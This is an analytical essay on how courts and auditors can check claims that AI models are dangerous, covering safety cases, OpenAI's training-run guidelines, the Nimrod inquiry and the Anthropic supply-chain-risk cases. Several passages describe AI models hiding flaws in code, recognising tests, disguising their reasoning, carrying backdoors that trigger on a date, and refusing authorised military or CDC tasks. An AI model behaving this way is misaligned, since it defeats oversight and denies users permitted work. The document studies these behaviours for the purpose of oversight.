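Rerunning a test also settles only the claims that the test addresses. An expert can test whether a method works on the June version of Fable 5, but not whether a foreign intelligence service was using it. If an informant is the only source for that claim, the judge is again reading a file alone, and should ask the officials who wrote it how they know and what evidence points the other way.

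## Checking the procedure and checking the substance

A judge who asks officials how they know a model is dangerous is doing procedural scrutiny, while a judge who has an expert rerun the officials' test is doing substantive scrutiny. A reviewer with little access can usually do more procedural scrutiny than substantive scrutiny, because records of who did what and when are often less sensitive than the findings themselves.

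### Telling the two apart

If officials had taken the same steps but the model had turned out to be harmless, the answer to a substantive question might change, but the answer to a procedural question would not. Two questions can look alike even though one is procedural and the other is substantive.

| Question | Kind of scrutiny | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials compare the model with its competitors? | Procedural | The reviewer only has to find the comparison in the file |
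| Did they choose the right competitors? | Substantive | The reviewer has to know what the competitors can do |
| Did the testers make as many attempts as their own plan required? | Procedural | The reviewer can count them |
| Were that many attempts enough? | Substantive | It depends on how rare a dangerous success is |
| Did the officials believe their stated reason? | Procedural | People can sincerely believe something false |
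| Do the stated facts support the decision? | Both | Anyone can spot a missing step, but it may take an expert to see whether it matters |

### Five signs that a reviewer can check

Reasons that officials wrote down before they acted are better evidence of why they acted than reasons they give afterwards, when they know what they have to defend. A reviewer can often check whether the reasons came first from the dates, authors and titles of documents, while the text stays secret. But officials can make up their minds, ask a colleague for a supporting memo, and announce the decision the next day. The memo's date is genuine, but the memo had no influence on the decision. So the reviewer should find out who asked for the memo and what the decision-maker had told other people before it was written.

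Officials who fear a particular harm have good reason to look for the least burdensome way to prevent it, while officials who mainly want to hurt a company do not. A file that seriously compares several measures therefore supports the stated grounds. But officials can easily pad such a file with options that nobody would choose, such as a ban, a slightly shorter ban and doing nothing. To check for this, the reviewer can ask the restricted company what it would have offered, without showing it any secrets, and then look for that offer in the file.

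If a model's abilities make it dangerous, other models with the same abilities are dangerous too, so officials who restrict only one should explain why. A hostile official can avoid having to explain by choosing a threshold that only one company's model exceeds. Agreed measures of capability would make that harder, but good ones don't exist yet. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published.

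People who are really afraid of something usually act like it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned that developing and testing models inside the company was becoming riskier. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had cut its research clusters off from the internet and now monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools. These precautions are consistent with the warning, but the account is the company's own, and someone would have to inspect the network to confirm it. An organization that holds the evidence can also publicize a sacrifice that barely affected it. OpenAI says its pause in training hurt its competitive position, and an auditor could test that by asking which projects were delayed and by how much. Oversight bodies can check governments in the same way. If a ministry calls a model too dangerous for its contractors,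 it should be able to explain why its own staff still use it.

The last sign is that the company had a chance to reply. A reply might show that the officials are wrong, so they are more likely to invite one if they trust their case. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. In a sham version, the company gets an hour to reply and no details, and someone has already signed the decision. The reviewer can compare the drafts from before and after the reply, and ask why the officials rejected any correction. In a real emergency, officials may have to act first, but they can still hear the company within days.

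For most of these signs, a reviewer learns more from absence than from presence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks a decision has a 50% chance of being sound, and that officials write a memo of their reasons beforehand in 90% of sound decisions and 60% of unsound ones. Finding a memo raises the chance to only 60%, but finding none lowers it to 20%. If officials then learn to write memos routinely, so that 85% of unsound decisions have one too, finding a memo raises the chance to just 51%.

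### What US courts require of an agency's reasons

American administrative law imposes duties on federal agencies that correspond to some of these signs. These duties do not bind a company that withholds its own model, but an auditor can ask it the same questions.

*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) concerned managers of a utility company who bought its preferred shares while planning its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company, citing principles that courts had set for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not justify the refusal. Government lawyers argued that the Commission's experience with such reorganisations also justified it, but the Commission had not relied on that experience when it decided. The Court held that it could judge the decision only on the grounds the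 Commission had used.

The case went back to the Commission, which issued the same order with reasons drawn from its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. An agency can therefore still reach the same result under the rule against reasons invented afterwards. But it must take responsibility for its real reasons, and its lawyers cannot search the file for others to use in court.

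An agency may still explain its original reasons more fully, but it has to make a new decision if it wants to rely on new ones. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), a case about ending protection from deportation for people brought to the United States as children.

A secret reason can still satisfy the rule in *Chenery*, since a judge can read a classified memo in private and check its date. Vague reasons are a bigger problem. If an agency says only that a model threatens national security, almost any later explanation will look like an elaboration. A reviewer should therefore ask for a specific reason at the start, even if only the judge can see it.

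In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court examined how an agency got from the facts to its decision. The government had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981 the road safety agency scrapped the requirement. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in almost all their cars, and the agency doubted that these belts would get many more people to wear one, because they would be easy to detach.

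All nine justices found that the agency should have considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags, which the agency itself had earlier found to work. Five justices also rejected its reasoning about automatic belts. They pointed out that an ordinary belt protects only people who buckle it every time, whereas an automatic belt stays on until someone detaches it. The other four thought the agency had explained that point well enough.

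The justices took the agency's own facts and found a gap between them and the decision, without having to work out how many lives airbags would save. A reviewer can do the same with a redacted justification if the facts and the reasoning are both visible. Suppose an order bans a model because users can get past its filters, and the visible text never mentions fixing the filters. The reviewer can ask why without knowing how the bypass works.

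*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned whether an official's stated reason was sincere. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Records showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Justice Department agreed only after Ross had contacted the attorney general. It then declined to meet Census Bureau staff to discuss other ways of getting the data.

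The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the voting-rights explanation seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back. The government dropped the question soon afterwards. The Court also held that adding the question was a reasonable choice on the evidence, so Ross might have won with an honest explanation. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that officials often have unstated reasons, including political ones, and that these alone do not make a decision unlawful. He objected that this explanation was too far from the evidence of what had happened. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before overturned a decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

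The challengers would probably have lost on the documents the government first chose to file. After the lawsuit began, the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material, which contained much of the evidence against Ross. Reviewers who suspect a contrived reason should therefore ask for the messages officials exchanged before they began preparing a file for others to read.

### How a safety case supports its claim

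An official can follow the procedure correctly and still be wrong about the model. To check the decision itself, a reviewer has to examine the facts and the reasoning, which is easier if the holder has set them out in a form that others can challenge. A safety case is meant to set them out in this way. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

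A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and narrower claims below. Suppose a developer has barred its staff from using a coding model that sometimes hid flaws in the code it wrote, and now wants to let them use it for three months. The main claim in the developer's safety case is that very few hidden flaws will reach customers, and three narrower claims support it.

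| Narrower claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The model seldom hides flaws | It hid none in 2,000 test tasks | The tests resembled real work, and the model could not tell that they were tests |
| A monitoring program catches most hidden flaws | It caught 190 of the 200 that testers planted | The model's flaws are no harder to spot than the testers' |
| Staff act on alarms in time | They dealt with 98 of the last 100 before the code went out | They will be as quick when there are more alarms |

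A reviewer can challenge the main claim for being vague. "Very few" could mean two flaws or two hundred, so the developer should give a number. The reviewer can challenge the evidence by checking the totals against the logs and asking whether anyone left out failed runs. The argument is often the weakest part, because developers tend to put their effort into tests and assume the tests are relevant.

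The test sample may also be too small to support the claim. If the model hid no flaws in 2,000 tasks, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.15%. Over 100,000 real tasks, that would allow up to 150 hidden flaws. The monitor would miss 5% of them, and staff would be too late for 2% of the rest, so about ten could reach customers. If the model is better at hiding flaws than the testers were and the monitor catches only half, more than 75 could reach customers.

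The reviewer can do this without seeing the code, the logs or the monitor, as long as the developer discloses the claims, the arguments and a few totals. A government that bans a model is claiming that the model is dangerous rather than safe, but a reviewer can examine its case in the same way.

Feakins and colleagues think that many safety cases for AI are weak in the argument linking the evidence to the main claim. In one published template, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A reader learns that the system could not complete some hacking tests, but has to guess why that rules out every new attack.

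They also object that this work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. In aviation, they write, an engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. They want developers to record what they did about each hazard from the start, including changes to training, and to keep the case up to date until they retire the system. They think a more dangerous system needs a more careful organisation around it, so they criticise other researchers' suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems.

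The comparison with engines is limited because engineers know what each part of an engine is for, while nobody designs a large model's behaviour part by part. Its developer therefore has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues are still right that the development history helps a reviewer, because if a model behaves well in tests, it matters a great deal whether the developer trained it on those tests.

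Feakins and colleagues report a more basic doubt from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will probably notice the supporting evidence first. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case grows out of a search for hazards, so its writers have to gather evidence anyway. Which view is right about a given developer depends on whether anyone there has the job of looking for evidence that the system is unsafe.

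### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI wants to create such a job. On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published its guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps:

1. The training team writes a case covering how it will discourage bad behaviour during training, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor it.
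2. Another employee writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
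5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks the training run. The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. Developers should also use versions of the model from partway through training to attack their own containment, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them.

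Much of this would help an outside reviewer. Uneditable records make later tampering difficult. The dissenting report could be even more useful, because it shows where an informed colleague thought the case was weakest. A reviewer with only a day at the company should probably ask for that report first, then read the training team's reply.

The steps can also become a formality. According to 卜, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time. If acknowledging it takes one click, a tired engineer could keep the run going without solving the problem. An auditor should therefore check what staff did after each alarm. Everyone with a veto also works for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops. The guidelines make safety part of senior leaders' performance reviews, which is meant to offset this.

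The dissenter is also an employee, and can be fired. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety case programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about why they were fired. But if staff believe the researchers' account, they may soften their dissenting reports, and an auditor could ask them about that in private.

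The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage. It added that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe, and calls it a pure technical failure with no enemy involvement.

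BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod aircraft, drew up its safety case with a Ministry of Defence team between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. On paper, the Nimrod therefore had what a procedural reviewer might look for: a structured search for hazards, a customer who accepted the work, and an outside firm that approved it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister specialising in aviation, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no statutory powers and, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, worked on Ministry of Defence premises with some of the ministry's own staff. He still criticised the ministry and both companies, and named individuals. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed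 the key dangers.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces part of the inquiry's executive summary, according to which BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified" (not rated for seriousness). A hazard could be both, so the figures cannot be added together. According to the inquiry, BAE Systems did not tell its customer how much remained undone when it handed the work over, and QinetiQ gave its approval without reading BAE Systems' reports.

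Where the safety case did reach a conclusion, it could be badly wrong. It rated fuel leaks as improbable, meaning one or two in the life of the whole fleet, although the RAF's own board of inquiry found about 40 a year. Anyone who compared the rating with the existing maintenance records would have seen the contradiction.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a form-filling exercise, whose writers thought they were documenting what everyone already knew. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports his answer that, judged on past incidents alone, the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform would also have looked safe the day before they were destroyed. Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but a fire that needs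 a leak and a hot pipe in the same place may take decades to happen, and the aircraft had changed over that time.

A procedural check would have caught part of this, because someone with no knowledge of aircraft could have counted the open hazards and refused to sign. But closing them all on paper would not have made the aircraft safe. To find the danger that killed the crew, someone had to notice that fuel could reach the hot pipe and compare the rating for leaks with the maintenance records.

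Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In December 2009 the government announced a new military aviation authority and changes to how it manages airworthiness, as UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records.

### Does procedural review reward paperwork?

Critics of procedural review can point to the Nimrod and argue that such review rewards whoever writes the tidiest file. A large company can hire people to write memos and lists of options, while an official who acts quickly and honestly in an emergency may have almost nothing in writing. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, says the company's problem is its culture, not a missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI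 safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a reviewer who checks only that every launch has a report will miss the problem.

The best reply to the critics is that a false file is easier to write than to keep consistent. Ross had a formal request from the Justice Department, but his staff's earlier emails showed that his own department had solicited it. A reviewer should therefore prefer records that people made for some other purpose, such as messages, maintenance logs and calendars. Tracing one statement, such as a single rating, back to its data will also often reveal more than confirming that all the forms are there. These checks don't fully answer the critics, because sincere people can keep an honest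 and complete record of a bad argument.

### Can a judge or regulator assess the substance?

Substantive review would catch that bad argument, but the reviewer may not be competent to do it. This is a problem for regulators as well as judges, since a regulator may have only a handful of specialists to check the work of thousands of engineers. Reviewers who have seen only part of the evidence may overrule people who understand the system better. Even specialists disagree about what a test proves. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the world might ideally allow dangerous AI development only with an internationally approved safety case, but they found this hard even to discuss because AI safety was so poorly understood. They also warned that evaluators might remain unable to assess many important properties of AI systems because the science of evaluation was so young. Tests have improved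 since then, but models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

However, many serious mistakes can be seen without special skill. The justices in *State Farm* did not need to be engineers to ask about airbags, and someone could notice that 40 leaks a year did not fit the word "improbable" without understanding fuel systems. Where the dispute is technical, a court or regulator can get an expert. It is also much easier for a reviewer to find that the evidence does not support a claim than for the developer to find out how dangerous the model is. In the coding example, a reviewer could reject the developer's case because 2,000 tests are too few, without having an opinion on whether the model hides flaws.

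The objection is stronger for judgements that calculation cannot settle, such as whether a 5% chance of a serious attack justifies taking a useful model away from millions of people. A reviewer can insist that the holder state the 5% figure openly and explain where it came from. But expertise in AI does not settle how much risk is worth taking, and when a government makes the decision, the law may leave that choice to officials.

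## Deference to the party that holds the evidence

An official can be entitled to decide how much risk is acceptable and still be wrong about how large the risk is. Suppose a minister bans a model, saying there is a 5% chance of someone using it in a serious attack this year, and that 5% is too high. Judges might accept the figure out of deference to *knowledge*, because her advisers have seen more evidence and understand it better. They might accept that 5% is too high out of deference to *responsibility*, because parliament gave her that decision and voters can remove her.

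Judges should defer less to the minister's knowledge if they have read the same evidence, or if her earlier figures turned out to be wrong. They should defer just as much to her responsibility for deciding how much risk the country takes, because parliament did not give them that decision. But her authority does not make the 5% figure correct, and if she has no evidence for it, judges should not defer to her as better informed.

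A developer that withholds its own model has no public responsibility of this kind. It can usually decline to release a product without giving a reason, so an auditor cannot overrule it. But this freedom does not make its stated reason more likely to be true.

### Four premises

The usual argument for deferring to a government mixes the two kinds of deference. It has four premises:

- Officials have more information than the reviewer.
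- They are better at interpreting it.
- They answer to the public for the result, and the reviewer does not.
- Wrongly overruling them could cost lives, while wrongly upholding them usually costs money.

If all four are true, a reviewer should normally uphold the officials' decision unless it is clearly wrong. Each is often true but has important exceptions.

Officials usually know more about threats, but in a dispute over an AI system the company usually knows more about how the system works, so the reviewer should not defer to either side on everything. The reviewer also hears only what officials say, which may differ from what they believe. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and officials who assess it honestly are right 95% of the time. If they are always honest and call the model dangerous, there is a 95% chance that it is. But if in 30% of cases they want to hurt the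 company and would call any model dangerous, the chance is only 74%. If their honest assessments were always right, the chance would rise only to 77%, whereas cutting the share of dishonest cases to 10% would raise it to 87%. The reviewer may therefore learn more by investigating the officials' motives than by confirming their expertise.

An agency's expertise is a reason to defer to its assessment only if its experts made that assessment. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, including section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The department's regulations require the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under that section. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote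 the assessment instead, while he was negotiating a contract with Anthropic. He said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI because it had the expertise. That may well be true, but his talks with Anthropic were going badly, so he was poorly placed to judge whether the company was a threat.

Secrecy weakens the premise about accountability, because voters and legislators can only judge what they find out. Congress tried to address this in section 3252, which requires the Secretary of Defense to tell its committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Secretary Pete Hegseth sent six identical letters that left out this information. Elections also do little to protect an unpopular company, since voters who dislike it may be happy to see it treated unfairly.

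The premise about the harm mistakes could do bears on what to do, not what to believe. It also supports caution more than it supports deferring to officials, so it would count against a government that wanted to loosen a restriction. The D.C. Circuit (2026) relied on this premise in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation while Anthropic's challenge went ahead. In a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

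But how much harm a mistaken ruling does depends on what it makes the government do. Rita Lin, the California judge, left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying from Anthropic. She noted that the government had obeyed her temporary order for five months without identifying any harm from it. It may have identified none partly because the other designation stayed in force during those months.

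### Why lack of access is not a reason for trust

If officials decide which evidence judges see, the judges should not trust them about the rest. Suppose judges defer more when they see less. Officials with strong evidence would win whether or not they showed it. The rule would therefore help officials with weak evidence, who would lose if the judges read it but could win by withholding it.

A judge who has read none of the evidence should be unsure, but she can still form a view from public facts, such as the officials' record and conduct. If the party holding the evidence really cannot disclose it, that party's silence counts neither for nor against it.

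Deference to a minister's responsibility doesn't depend on who can see the evidence. If she has the right to decide that 5% is too high, she still has it when the judges have read her whole file. Judges who want to defer because they cannot see the evidence should therefore ask whether they are deferring to her knowledge or to her responsibility. They can ask to read the file in private before relying on her knowledge. When they defer to her responsibility, they can leave the choice to her and still require evidence for the facts.

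### What Judge Lin found

The government filed its entire administrative record on the court's public docket, so Lin could read all of it and worked from the same documents as Anthropic. The record contained few documents about the supposed risk, and she called it "slim".

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude or be designated a supply chain risk. That Friday he announced on X that he was directing his department to make the designation and that the decision was final. Michael's assessment, a four-page memorandum containing all of the government's reasoning, is dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Only one supporting document predates the announcement, a preliminary report by an outside firm dated two days after the ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the alleged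 risks.

Michael warned mainly that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He repeated the first warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but his second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates to the model. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

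Anthropic had given evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a Claude model once the model is running on military systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government disputed none of this. It had been auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding, but the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

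The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was a lack of trust in the company. Michael had based this distrust partly on what he called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin thought that several of the government's actions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, though some are stronger evidence than others. At the February meeting, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. Lin reasoned that this would have made the company essential to national security instead of a threat to it. This is weak evidence, because a government can need a product and still distrust its maker.

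Michael's email of 4 March, the day after the designation, is much more damaging. In it he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "I think we are very close here," referring to a new contract. Yet the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If Michael believed that, he could not have expected a signed contract to remove the danger.

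Lin also pointed to the government's talks with Anthropic about using its Mythos model, and to news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. This evidence is only moderately strong. The NSA's reported use counts for more than NASA's because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and answers to Hegseth. But officials may have thought that a powerful model for defending software was worth some risk.

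Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that even "maximum deference" could not save the designation, because nobody had given a specific reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model. She did not have to substitute her own estimate of a technical risk for the Pentagon's, since the government had already abandoned or conceded the technical points that would have set Anthropic apart.

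### The government's argument about opaque models

The government's case is better than Michael's memorandum. Nobody can inspect a large model and list everything it will do. A supplier could train its next version to perform badly on tasks the supplier disapproves of, which the government's lawyers called "model poisoning", and the customer's tests might not reveal it. The worry is technically sound. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

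Any supplier could do this, so the government needed a reason to single out Anthropic, and cited several incidents. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the company's limits. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. And in 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

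Anthropic had answers to the last two. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the CDC's problem. The December conversation is harder to dismiss, because a commander can't wait to reach a supplier by phone. But it concerned permission under a contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that on military systems.

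A supplier that openly objects to certain uses may be somewhat more likely than its rivals to build a model that resists them, but a company planning secret sabotage would be foolish to announce its objections first.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over its lawful military uses.

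This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a weaker reason for a designation. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that concern in his memorandum.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The other designation relied on section 4713 of Title 41, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed to share the government's worry about opaque models. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work the way the government wanted. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular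 overreach".

The court ruled two to one on 25 September. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its actions. His central finding was that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the department thought necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Katsas noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. He also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

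The majority considered both Anthropic's motive for restricting Claude and the government's motive for acting. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the government's motive, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that criticises the ruling, reports that the majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failure of the contract talks. Lin had found such a connection for the parallel designation.

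Henderson disagreed about what the law covers. According to ABC News, she wrote that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that allows the government to blacklist a supplier. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic *did* fall within the legal definition, which must be a slip. US judges owe agencies little deference on this kind of question, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

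The majority's point about built-in restrictions seems to conflict with Lin's finding that the limits in Anthropic's usage policy were purely contractual. Both can be right, because a company that has no remote control over a model may still have trained it to decline certain requests. The Pentagon could easily measure how much this matters, because it tests each version before using it. It could report how often ClaudeGov, the version made for national security customers, refuses authorised tasks, and how often competing models refuse the same ones. A high refusal rate for ClaudeGov alone would strongly support the majority's view, while a low rate would leave only the fear that Anthropic might change a future version.

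### Did the statutes or the deference make the difference?

Both sides agree that the two laws are different. Anthropic called section 4713 "a different statutory authority" in its brief. After Lin ruled, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The difference in the laws' wording explains some of the disagreement between the courts.

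| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Does the wording of the laws explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No | Largely. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary"; section 4713 covers anyone who may "manipulate" the product |
| Is it enough that the supplier could alter a future model? | No, because many suppliers could | Yes, because the fear was reasonable | Partly |
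| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its public criticism? | Yes | No, it reacted to the failed talks | No |
| Did the Pentagon have to hear Anthropic first? | Yes, it had shown no emergency | No, the Iran war began within days of the dispute | Hardly |
| Did it properly rule out milder measures? | No, it only asserted that none would work | Yes | Hardly, because both laws require this finding |

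The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on hostility. A judge could agree with Lin about section 3252 and with Katsas about section 4713 without contradiction.

The question about public criticism is different, because the First Amendment is the same whichever law the Pentagon uses. The courts were not reviewing exactly the same acts, since Lin also considered the posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and barred it from government work, which made retaliation easier to prove. But Hegseth signed both designations within days of his post, and in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. So the majority apparently gave Hegseth a benefit of the doubt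 about his motive that Lin did not.

The majority deferred to Hegseth mostly because the decision was his responsibility. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. In December 2025, the same two judges had allowed Hegseth to enforce a ban on transgender military service, because a lower court had given "insufficient deference" to his judgement. Fox News' *Federal appeals court lets Pentagon reinstate transgender service ban* quotes the dissenting judge's objection that there was no evidence Hegseth or Trump had consulted uniformed military leaders first. These are only two cases, but they suggest that Katsas and Rao defer heavily to a defence secretary even when a colleague thinks the evidence is weak.

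Hegseth is entitled to that deference when he decides how much unreliability the armed forces can tolerate. It is less clear why he should get it when he judges whether Anthropic was likely to tamper with Claude. The phrase "reasonably feared" covers both questions, so the majority could uphold the designation without saying how likely tampering was.

Classified evidence apparently played no part in either of these cases, although the government may have had important secret evidence when it separately restricted Anthropic's models in June. In California the whole record was public. In Washington the law allows secret submissions to the judges, but the Clearinghouse's list of docket entries, which runs to 26 August, includes no classified filing, and published accounts of the opinion mention none. This is strong evidence but not proof, because an excluded company cannot always know what judges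 have read in private. If there was no secret submission, the majority cannot have deferred because it believed the Pentagon had shown the judges something the public had not seen.

Both disputes may continue. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, repeating all its arguments, and the case was still open in mid-November. Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. The government had appealed against Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The firm's article of 13 November mentions no appeal against her August ruling.

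### A British comparison

The UK Supreme Court separated the two kinds of deference more clearly in *Begum* (2021). Shamima Begum left London in 2015, aged 15, to join Islamic State in Syria. In 2019, the Home Secretary took away her British citizenship on national security grounds. She was in a detention camp and could not take an effective part in her appeal, so the Court of Appeal ordered the government to let her into Britain. It reasoned that the authorities could manage any danger, for example by arresting her when she arrived.

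The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. Lord Reed wrote that the Court of Appeal had made its own assessment of national security without any relevant evidence and had preferred it to the Home Secretary's. He gave two reasons for respecting the Home Secretary's assessment: institutional capacity, which is close to deference to knowledge, and democratic accountability, which is a form of deference to responsibility.

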